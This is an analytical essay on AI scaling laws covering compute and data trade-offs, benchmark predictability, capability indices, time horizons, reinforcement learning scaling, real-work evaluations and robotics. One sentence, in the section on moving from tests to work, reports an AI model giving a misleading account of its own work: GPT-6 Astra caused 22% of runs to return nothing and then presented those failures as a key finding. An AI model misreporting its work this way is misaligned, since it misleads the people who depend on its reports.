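Neither theory predicts where the power law ends. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, it should hold until the regions are as small as the finest detail in the data. In Liu's theory, the interference should disappear once the network is wide enough to store every feature separately. But nobody knows how fine the detail in human language is or how many features it has, so both theories are compatible with the trend ending soon or continuing for many more orders of magnitude.

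Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than their data law allowed, because the recommended amount of data grew so slowly. They estimated that the two curves crossed at about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. They conjectured that language models might reach their maximum performance at that point.

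PaLM passed that amount of compute in 2022, and Grok 4 used nearly 600 times as much. The contradiction was the best-known estimate of where scaling would end, but it came largely from the mistaken split, which resulted from errors in small experiments. If data grows as C^0.50 instead of C^0.27, Kaplan's data limit falls as C^(−0.048), almost as fast as the compute law's C^(−0.050), and the two cross at a much larger amount of compute.

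### Can compute stand in for data?

Avoiding that limit requires a great deal of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run that used as much compute as Grok 4's, all of it on predicting text, would need about 40 trillion tokens. A run of 10³¹ FLOP, the median for Cotra's short-horizon anchor, would need about 6 quadrillion.

Chinchilla's formula, with the corrected constants, can be used to estimate the effect of running out of text. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and made the model infinitely large, the loss would fall only to 1.892, because the data term would remain. A developer who could increase both model size and text would reach the same loss with only about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

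That calculation assumes that the model sees each piece of text once. Developers can repeat text, and Hoffmann and colleagues repeated some sources, including Wikipedia, which they used about 3.4 times. Repetition risks overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Kaplan and colleagues' standard run passed over its 22 billion tokens about six times, and they saw no overfitting except possibly in the largest models. They didn't compare those passes with training on an equal amount of fresh text, so their result doesn't show how much less a model learns from a repeated token than from a new one.

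Their experiments with smaller datasets show that repetition can't fully replace new text. Even with large models trained until the loss on unseen text stopped improving, cutting the data to a tenth raised that loss by about 24%.

Synthetic data, or text written by AI models, is another way to turn compute into training material. It is most promising where a computer can check the output, for example by running a program or verifying a proof, because the check adds information that the original text may not have contained. Without a check, a model can rephrase what it has learned in a form that is easier to learn from, but it cannot supply facts missing from its own training data. The number of human-written tokens that one synthetic token can replace probably varies a lot between subjects.

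*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) is the most direct test of whether compute can replace data. The researchers fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss that unlimited compute could reach. They trained on the text repeatedly and used regularisation, which discourages a network from memorising. With suitable regularisation, loss fell along a power law as models grew, so the researchers could estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. They achieved an even lower loss with ensembling, which means training several models independently and combining their predictions.

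Their best combination matched the baseline method while using 5.17 times less data. A single model an eighth of the ensemble's size could learn from it and keep 83% of the benefit of ensembling, so the gain doesn't require running an enormous system afterwards. In a test on mathematical text, the same methods needed 17.5 times less data than ordinary continued training.

Compute can therefore substitute for data, but the 200-million-token experiment suggests that with these methods it can replace at most about a fivefold increase in data. In ordinary scaling, model size grows in proportion to data, so a fivefold increase in data means using about 27 times the compute. Training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, so unlimited compute on a fixed dataset would make up for roughly two years of missing data growth. The gain also depended on changing the training method, which fits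 the steady-progress reading better than the frozen-methods one, on which existing methods would be enough.

The limit could be higher or lower for real models. The experiment used 7,000 times less text than Chinchilla, and the researchers rely on fitted scaling laws to predict that the advantage will persist with larger datasets. They also had to extrapolate the loss at infinite size, and Chinchilla's two values for E show how uncertain such an estimate can be.

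## Does more training compute bring abilities that matter?

A forecaster who could predict a model's loss exactly still wouldn't know what the model could do, because loss doesn't measure correct answers on a test or finished jobs for an employer. The effect of lower loss on either depends partly on how the work is graded.

### Why smooth progress can look like a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model's chance of completing the task correctly is then p²⁰. Suppose also that the chance of a mistake on each step follows a power law, halving with every tenfold increase in training compute.

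| Training compute | Chance of a mistake per step | Average steps correct | Chance of finishing the task | −log of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 12 | 0.004% | 10.2 |
| 10 | 20% | 16 | 1% | 4.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 18 | 12% | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 19 | 36% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.5% | 19.5 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.25% | 19.75 | 78% | 0.25 |

When a test gives a mark for each correct step, scores improve steadily, though the gains gradually slow. Scores on a test that counts only finished tasks stay near zero at first, then climb steeply, and then level off. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that scaling had failed, while someone who saw only the next three might think a new ability had suddenly appeared.

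Large tests mix easy and hard tasks, so scores on them climb at different times and the average often rises smoothly. But if one of a task's 20 steps needs something the model never learns, the score on that task stays at zero, however well the model does the other 19. Early on, this permanent plateau looks the same as the temporary one in the table.

AI progress on the strategy video game Slay the Spire may recently have resembled the steep part of the table. A run takes hundreds of decisions, and a few bad ones can end it. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went in six months from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

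In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, started a long argument about such jumps by collecting tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, reported that over 92% of the jumps on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, the jumps turned into smooth curves.

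The scoring rule can produce the jump in scores, but the jump is still real for someone who needs the whole sum to be correct. Giving partial credit helps a forecaster see progress earlier, but it doesn't show how much progress will be enough.

### How well have people predicted scores?

The best-known successful predictions are in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which describes predicting GPT-4's loss from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success on programming problems from runs with at most a thousandth. For the second prediction, OpenAI fitted a power law to the average of the quantity in the last column of the table, which roughly halves from row to row even while the success rate jumps. The prediction was accurate for most groups of problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that small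 models solve at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems.

Epoch AI's David Owen tested prediction more broadly in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using eleven model families whose training compute covered five orders of magnitude. When he extrapolated one order of magnitude beyond the data, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks, were off by 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the error was 18 points, which can be the difference between a model that is useless for a task and one that does it fairly well. Davidson's best-guess gap between partial and full automation is four orders of magnitude, much further than Owen extrapolated.

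How predictable scaling looks also depends on which tasks researchers choose. Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024) trained 104 small models and accurately predicted the average error of larger ones from experiments that used 20 times less compute. They averaged over tasks on which small models already did clearly better than chance. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined published results on a less selective set of 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling on only 39% of them. On the others, scores stayed flat, jumped, fluctuated or even got worse as loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes, such as measuring loss on a different text, could change the pattern.

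Multiple-choice questions are part of the reason test scores are hard to predict from compute. A model answers correctly when it gives the right option more probability than any of the wrong ones, so its score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Loss on the right answer doesn't measure those. Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024, using five model families and twelve tests, that each step in turning loss into a multiple-choice score weakens the relationship with compute.

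Models with lower error are more useful on average, but lowering error doesn't reliably improve any particular ability. This is a problem for forecasts of full automation, because they depend on the last and hardest tasks rather than the average one.

### What happens near the top of a test

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, December 2025) fits a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for AGI, at 10²⁵ FLOP and flattens near 95%. Shukla concludes that "scale alone is no longer the path to AGI".

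The fit is very weak. Shukla bases the curve on only two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and takes its exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues. But in their formula, 0.34 describes how loss falls with model size, and the formula implies an exponent of only about 0.15 for compute. The compute figures are also doubtful. Shukla puts Llama 3 70B at 10²⁴ FLOP, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

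Scores did level off as predicted. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about 90% in late 2025. Grok 4 scored somewhat lower, though it was trained with about fifty times the compute that Shukla's curve requires for 90%. But scores on a test that ends at 100% have to level off. If a model starts at 50% and its odds of answering correctly triple with every tenfold increase in compute, its score rises to 75%, 90%, 96% and then 99%. The gains shrink from 25 points to less than three, even though the model improves at a constant rate. If some answers in the key are wrong, as they are in most large tests, scores stop rising even sooner.

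A plateau near the top therefore mainly means the test can no longer distinguish between good models. A plateau far below human scores, on questions known to have correct answers, would be better evidence of a limit. The 90% mark was also a poor stand-in for AGI, since models reached it and still couldn't do most jobs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

One way around ceilings is to combine many tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives every model a capability c and every benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness s, then looks for the values that best explain all the known scores through one formula:

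expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

A benchmark is most informative about models whose capability is close to its difficulty. As models reach the top scores on older benchmarks, newer ones provide more of the information, and two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same test. Epoch AI's index has an arbitrary scale, set by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version of the index, which gives better estimates of uncertainty.

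In Epoch AI's scores from before that change, GPT-4 had 126 in March 2023 and the best model thirteen months later had only 127. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 154. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the index kept rising, by about a point a month, after MMLU-Pro had stopped being informative. The overall score hides differences between fields. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra has a record 170 on mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software by 164 to 167.

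Comparing models that one company trained at about the same time with similar methods helps show how closely the index follows training compute. Within each generation of Llama, Meta trained the models on roughly the same amount of text, so compute grows in proportion to model size.

| Models compared | Increase in compute | ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 10-fold | 94 to 114 | 19 |
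| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 9-fold | 115 to 125 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 6-fold | 125 to 128 | 3.5 |

More compute goes with a higher score in each row. The shrinking gains look like diminishing returns, and some of that is expected, because making a model larger without giving it more text doesn't change the data term in Chinchilla's formula. But the last row is weak evidence, because Epoch AI's interval for the largest Llama runs from 115 to 131, which is much wider than the three-point gain.

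The relationship between training compute and ability is much looser across models from different years and companies. Gopher and Chinchilla used the same compute and scored 104 and 111. Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model from December 2024, used perhaps 40% more than either and scored 131, above GPT-4. Phi-4 learned partly from text that a larger OpenAI model had written, so its own training run doesn't account for all the compute behind it. Even so, we can't infer much about a model's ability from its training compute unless we also know when and how it was trained.

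### METR's time horizon

To estimate an AI system's time horizon, METR pays people with relevant skills to do a set of mostly software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. For each system, METR fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released two years later.

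The horizon is shorter when the work has to be more reliable. GPT-5's was over two hours at 50% reliability but under half an hour at 80%. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, compared with tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

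It is less clear that increasing task length by the same factor always represents the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to check how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

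Time horizons and training compute have both grown exponentially, so they follow each other closely on a chart. The same would be true of any other quantity that grew exponentially over those years, including research staff and spending on data. We therefore can't tell from the trend how much longer the horizon would be if a developer used ten times the compute and changed nothing else.

### The speed-up of 2024

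Both measures began to grow faster in 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but doubled every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025.

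The size of the speed-up depends on which dates are compared, because the best ECI score barely changed in the year after GPT-4. Given Fithian's result, the change in time horizons probably understates the speed-up, because the leading models had already made much of the easy progress below 30 minutes before the trend steepened.

Training compute kept growing about four- to fivefold a year, so faster compute growth is not the obvious explanation for the faster progress. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. This is a mixed result for compute-based forecasts, because progress was faster than expected, but a forecaster in early 2024 would have missed the change even with exact knowledge of how much compute future models would use.

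### GPT-4.5: a gain that few people wanted to buy

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. OpenAI researchers said in a company podcast that they had aimed to make a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, measured by effective compute, and thought they had succeeded. GPT-4.5's ECI score of 137 is 11 points above GPT-4's, close to the middle row of the Llama table. This comparison is loose because methods also improved in the two years between the models.

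GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, the cheaper model OpenAI's customers were using. In OpenAI's own tests, its accuracy on short factual questions rose from 38% to 62%, and its score on a mathematics competition rose from 9% to 37%. But o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had released a month earlier, scored 87% on the same competition. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens, thirty times as much as GPT-4o. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which scores within a point of GPT-4.5 on the ECI and cost $2 per million input tokens. OpenAI also announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in three months.

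GPT-4.5 improved about as much as one would expect from its size, although people often cite it as proof that scaling had stopped working. It failed commercially because other methods produced more useful improvement for far less money. Greenblatt observed that August that developers had finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and that progress had been somewhat faster than before but without any very large jumps.

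More compute can lower the loss and even raise test scores as predicted without producing something worth its price. Davidson's model depends on training runs being worth their price, because investors keep paying for larger runs only if the previous ones earned money.

### From tests to work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements an employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but every result would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was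 testing.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest. AI's value also jumps when it becomes good enough at a task for people to hand the task over, because until then someone has to check and repair its work. Epoch AI has already handed over its basic charts to AI, and has dropped that task from the test.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six newer models still fell short of Epoch's standard in November, including the two at the top of the ECI. One small organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and the people who set them also graded them. Still, if the models with the best test scores can't meet one employer's ordinary standard, we can't judge from the scores alone how much work AI can take over.

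METR has found a similar weakness. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

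The trend is more encouraging for paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Some of the gain came from better software around the models, which lets them use tools and check their work. Because the index gives no credit for unfinished projects, the scores could be on the steep part of a curve like the one in the 20-step example, but they would also fit a curve that levels off at 30%.

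Very little of this has reached national productivity figures. Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of rising share prices. Both figures measure extra spending, not what AI lets people produce. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large". Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* that Furman guessed in July that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019.

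These small numbers are only weak evidence that the models lack ability. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, also finds small effects on productivity, but notes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large gains, while some others had become less productive because they were paying people to experiment. If he is right, productivity could rise for years without further training runs. Furman forecasts that productivity growth will rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, which would be remarkable for any ordinary technology but far less than the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

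## Do reinforcement learning and longer reasoning scale in the same way?

Since late 2024, AI companies have put much of their new compute into *reinforcement learning* (RL) and longer reasoning. RL follows pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. During RL, the model attempts problems and learns from its successes and failures. Companies also let finished models reason for longer, which uses more inference compute for each question.

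At first, RL used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used only 3.75% as much compute for RL on its R1-Zero model as for pre-training. But OpenAI used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its first reasoning model, o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) warns that the cost of this later training is shutting out researchers with small budgets, much as the cost of pre-training had by early 2023.

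Neither Davidson's forecast nor Cotra's models reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning separately. Davidson lets inference compute replace some training compute, but he has no input for RL and would count any gain from it as effective compute. Cotra's horizon length comes closer, because it measures how long a model must work before it gets useful feedback.

### Learning from answers a computer can check

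The simplest form of RL needs problems with answers that a computer can check, such as sums with known results or programs that must pass a test. In most of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, each training step used 48 mathematics problems, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The training program subtracts the average, 0.25, from each score, which leaves +0.75 for each correct attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. It then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and the tokens in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

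The feedback is also sparse. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, but here it gets one score for an attempt of up to about 14,000 tokens. That is about 10,000 words, or roughly 50 minutes at the reading speed Cotra uses to define a subjective second. This falls in her medium-horizon band, although these models have already learned a great deal from text in pre-training, where feedback is immediate.

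### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on their experiments. They found that a curve with a ceiling fitted RL better than the power laws of pre-training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and C is the RL compute. R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, M is the compute needed to achieve half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one comparison, B was about 2 for the preferred method. When B is 2, compute of twice M achieves 80% of the possible gain, four times M achieves 94%, and ten times M achieves 99%. Pre-training power laws flatten much more gradually.

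In the largest run, which trained a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate up to 100,000. A larger model also followed its curve from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. These predictions are good, but they reach only two to three times beyond the fitted data, compared with about 190 times for Chinchilla. The held-back problems also came from the same collection as the training problems.

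The 100,000-hour run by Khatri and colleagues was small by commercial standards. Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, less than pre-training does, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts at problems. At that rate, the run used around 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's entire training used about five thousand times as much.

Muse Spark, a commercial model, is probably the largest system with a published RL curve from 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that success on training tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of RL steps, and that success on unseen tasks also improves smoothly. Meta doesn't say how much compute each step took, so outsiders can't compare its curve with other developers' curves.

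A straight line has no ceiling, but over a limited range it is hard to tell from an S-curve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both explained over 99% of the variation on average. When the runs continued to nearly twice the compute, the model training on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the one training on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Lu notes that the field has not agreed on a formula for either RL or inference compute.

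### What would a ceiling mean?

Taken literally, a fitted ceiling contradicts the assumption that more compute is enough. The ceiling (A) for Khatri and colleagues' best method was 0.61 ± 0.02, which would mean the model still fails on about 39% of attempts after unlimited RL.

However, the ceiling is specific to one combination of model, method and problems. When the researchers changed their starting method to do the arithmetic in the network's last layer more precisely, the ceiling, A, rose from 0.52 to 0.61. The change takes very little compute, yet according to the fitted curves, the older method would not have reached 0.61 at any scale. This is evidence against the frozen-methods reading. It is also a problem for the steady-progress reading, because such an improvement can't be measured in effective compute.

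More compute can raise the ceiling as well, if developers spend it on something other than extra RL steps. A larger model in the same study had a much higher ceiling, and it overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its progress at first but raised the ceiling. However, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which covers models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, finds that larger models learn more efficiently from RL but that this advantage starts to level off as models grow.

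The clearest link between pre-training and RL comes from chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles, with 36 combinations of the two stages. The lower a model's loss after pre-training, the better it did after RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Models pre-trained on more games also improved faster during RL. They found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

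So the familiar scaling laws may partly determine what RL can achieve. Shen and colleagues also warn that nobody can estimate a ceiling reliably until a run gets close to it, and most of their own runs did not get that close. Forecasters could easily be wrong if they infer a permanent limit from a short run or assume from a straight line that there is no limit.

### What does each further gain cost?

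In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord finds about the same slope for an Anthropic model and for several OpenAI models on a set of visual puzzles. For some other models and tests, accuracy levels off before 80%.

On that slope, accuracy rises 30 points with each tenfold increase, so every 10 points multiplies the cost by about 2.15. Suppose a model that answers 20% of questions correctly costs $1 per question:

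| Accuracy | Cost per question | Extra cost of the last 10 points | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1.00 | – | $5 |
| 30% | $2.15 | $1.15 | $7 |
| 40% | $4.64 | $2.49 | $12 |
| 50% | $10.00 | $5.36 | $20 |
| 60% | $21.54 | $11.54 | $36 |
| 70% | $46.42 | $24.88 | $66 |
| 80% | $100.00 | $53.58 | $125 |

The last 10 points cost more than all the earlier ones combined. Training is a one-off expense that a company can spread over millions of users, but these costs recur with every question.

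Instead of reasoning for longer, a model can make many separate attempts. If it has a chance p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Cheng and colleagues tested a model that solved 3.8% of problems in a planning task called BoxNet on a single attempt. If every problem had been equally hard, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. The model solved only 34%, because it had almost no chance of solving most of the rest. More attempts therefore soon add little, since the model has already solved most of the problems it can realistically solve. Someone also has to pick out the correct attempt, which is easy if the attempts are computer programs and there is a good test for them, but hard if they are business plans.

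RL changed both success rates. After training on mathematics, the model solved 9.9% of BoxNet problems at the first attempt and 51% within 1,024 attempts. But on several other tasks, especially in mathematics, RL raised success on one attempt and lowered it over 1,024. Across 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues found that the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Even so, about one in eight of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. In chess, RL mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred on easy puzzles. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, and sometimes strengthened wrong ones.

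Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some newer models keep improving with inference compute well beyond the most they used on any one task in training. Tillman expects companies to extend this with better memory management and teams of agents. That would make longer tasks possible, though they might still be expensive.

### Ord's case that RL is running out

Ord argues that increasing RL compute improves performance far less than increasing pre-training compute did. In OpenAI's charts, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised o1's AIME score from about 33% to 66%, half the gain from the same increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% would therefore take 10,000 times as much RL compute. Results for o1 and o3 together roughly agree, with scores rising from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

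To compare RL with pre-training, Ord uses two earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute does as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same improvement, RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, which was the usual step between GPT models up to GPT-4.

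These gains required little extra compute at first because RL was such a small part of training. Increasing RL tenfold, from 1% of pre-training compute to 10%, raised total training compute by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as an xAI chart suggests it already did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord wrote in November 2025 that RL might bring another jump or two in reasoning but would then cost too much to scale further.

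The comparison between RL and inference is based on measurements, though mostly from one company and one competition. The millionfold figure is much less certain, and Ord calls it an educated guess. It relies on two estimates that predate reasoning models, one of them from Jones's study of programs that play board games.

One reply is that companies won't run today's methods a million times longer if they can find better ones, and Khatri and colleagues show that methods differ in both their efficiency and the best performance they can reach. RL can also reduce the compute needed for inference. When Meta penalised Muse Spark for long reasoning during training, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, although its answers later grew longer again.

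Shen and colleagues' results also count against the idea that RL soon stops being worth the money. For their smallest model in this comparison, the optimal share of compute for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When they extrapolated across model sizes, the share rose from about 20% to 28%. These models were tiny and the task was chess, but the pattern suggests increasing RL and pre-training together, whereas Ord's calculation of what a further millionfold increase in RL would cost assumes that RL grows alone.

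Results from 2026 are better than his conclusion might suggest. In January, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that increases in RL compute were producing major gains. GPT-6 Astra scores 16 points above GPT-5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a bigger gain than the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of Grok 4's total.

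Models therefore improved a great deal without anything close to a millionfold increase in training compute. This suggests that the relationship between compute and ability in the o1 and o3 charts is specific to the methods used at the time. It doesn't refute Ord, who expected some further gains, and companies publish too little to show how much of the improvement came from extra RL, better methods or longer reasoning.

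### Does it carry over to work that nobody can check automatically?

Cheng and colleagues used RL to train two models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks, including coding, planning and general knowledge, one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen3's training helped with coding but not with everything else. The researchers' explanation is that RL favours strategies that work in mathematics and suppresses others, so a model improves on tasks where the favoured strategies also work and gets worse on tasks that need the suppressed ones.

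Earlier experiments that they summarise were more encouraging, because skills learned through RL carried over to new tasks better than skills learned by imitating worked solutions. Together, the results show that transfer happens, but that success in one subject is a poor guide to which other subjects will improve.

The results of reinforcement learning depend on how varied the training is, as well as on how much compute it uses. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that act through tools such as web browsers. Two runs with identical compute ended 14 percentage points apart, purely because the researchers divided the data differently between new tasks, new environments and repeated attempts. By their fitted exponents, doubling the number of separate websites, apps or code collections removes about 26% of the avoidable error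 (measured as the negative logarithm of the success rate), while doubling the attempts at the same tasks removes about 7%. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) similarly finds that extra compute makes more attempts per problem worthwhile only up to a point.

Developers can use compute to generate attempts at a task, but people or other AI systems have to supply the environments. Cotra worried that developers might have enough compute but still lack training environments, and this looks like a more serious problem for RL than it was for text. Based on work with games, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) doubt that every environment has a scaling law (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*).

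All these tests have a scoring rule, so they are better evidence about transfer between subjects than about work that only an expert can judge. For that kind of work, developers can replace the automatic check with ratings from humans or another AI model, both of which Lambert lists among the standard techniques. They can also pay for expertise, as Meta did when it worked with over 1,000 physicians on its training data for health questions. But a model that learns from a judge also learns the judge's mistakes, and cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of physicians' time.

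METR found in November that models were weak at work needing judgement, as we would expect if the gains from RL had limited transfer. The finding is only suggestive, because METR tested finished models and couldn't see how they would have done without the RL.

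## Are there scaling laws for robots and self-driving cars?

Forecasts of full economic automation, such as *GATE*, assume that more compute will eventually produce capable robots as well as capable software. Cotra's forecast may need robots too, because her definition of transformative AI includes economic growth. Davidson's mostly doesn't, because it covers cognitive work. However, some of the decisions he counts as cognitive, such as a plumber's, are much like those a robot's control program makes.

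Most of the robots in this research learn by imitation. People record demonstrations of a task, and a model learns to predict the next movement from the camera images and often a written instruction. A program that chooses a robot's movements is called a *policy*. Some researchers instead train a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each possible movement, and a planner uses these predictions to search for movements that lead to the desired result.

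### Data or compute?

A compute law describes the lowest error developers can reach with a given amount of training compute, provided they have enough data, while a data law describes how results improve with more recordings. Compute-based forecasts require a compute law. For language models the difference hardly mattered for years, because developers with more chips could train on more of the text that already existed. Robot developers with more chips still have to obtain more recordings.

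Most of the early evidence in robotics is about data. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, reviewed 327 papers on robots that use large pre-trained models. Only 13% compared results at different scales. Of these, 26 varied the amount of data, 22 varied the size of the model and one varied compute. For each experiment with at least three data points, they fitted a power law plus a constant to the robot's failure rate.

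| What the experiments varied | Number of fits | Median exponent | Typical range within one experiment | Increase needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 131 | −0.217 | 10-fold | 24-fold |
| Model size | 34 | −0.172 | 10-fold | 56-fold |
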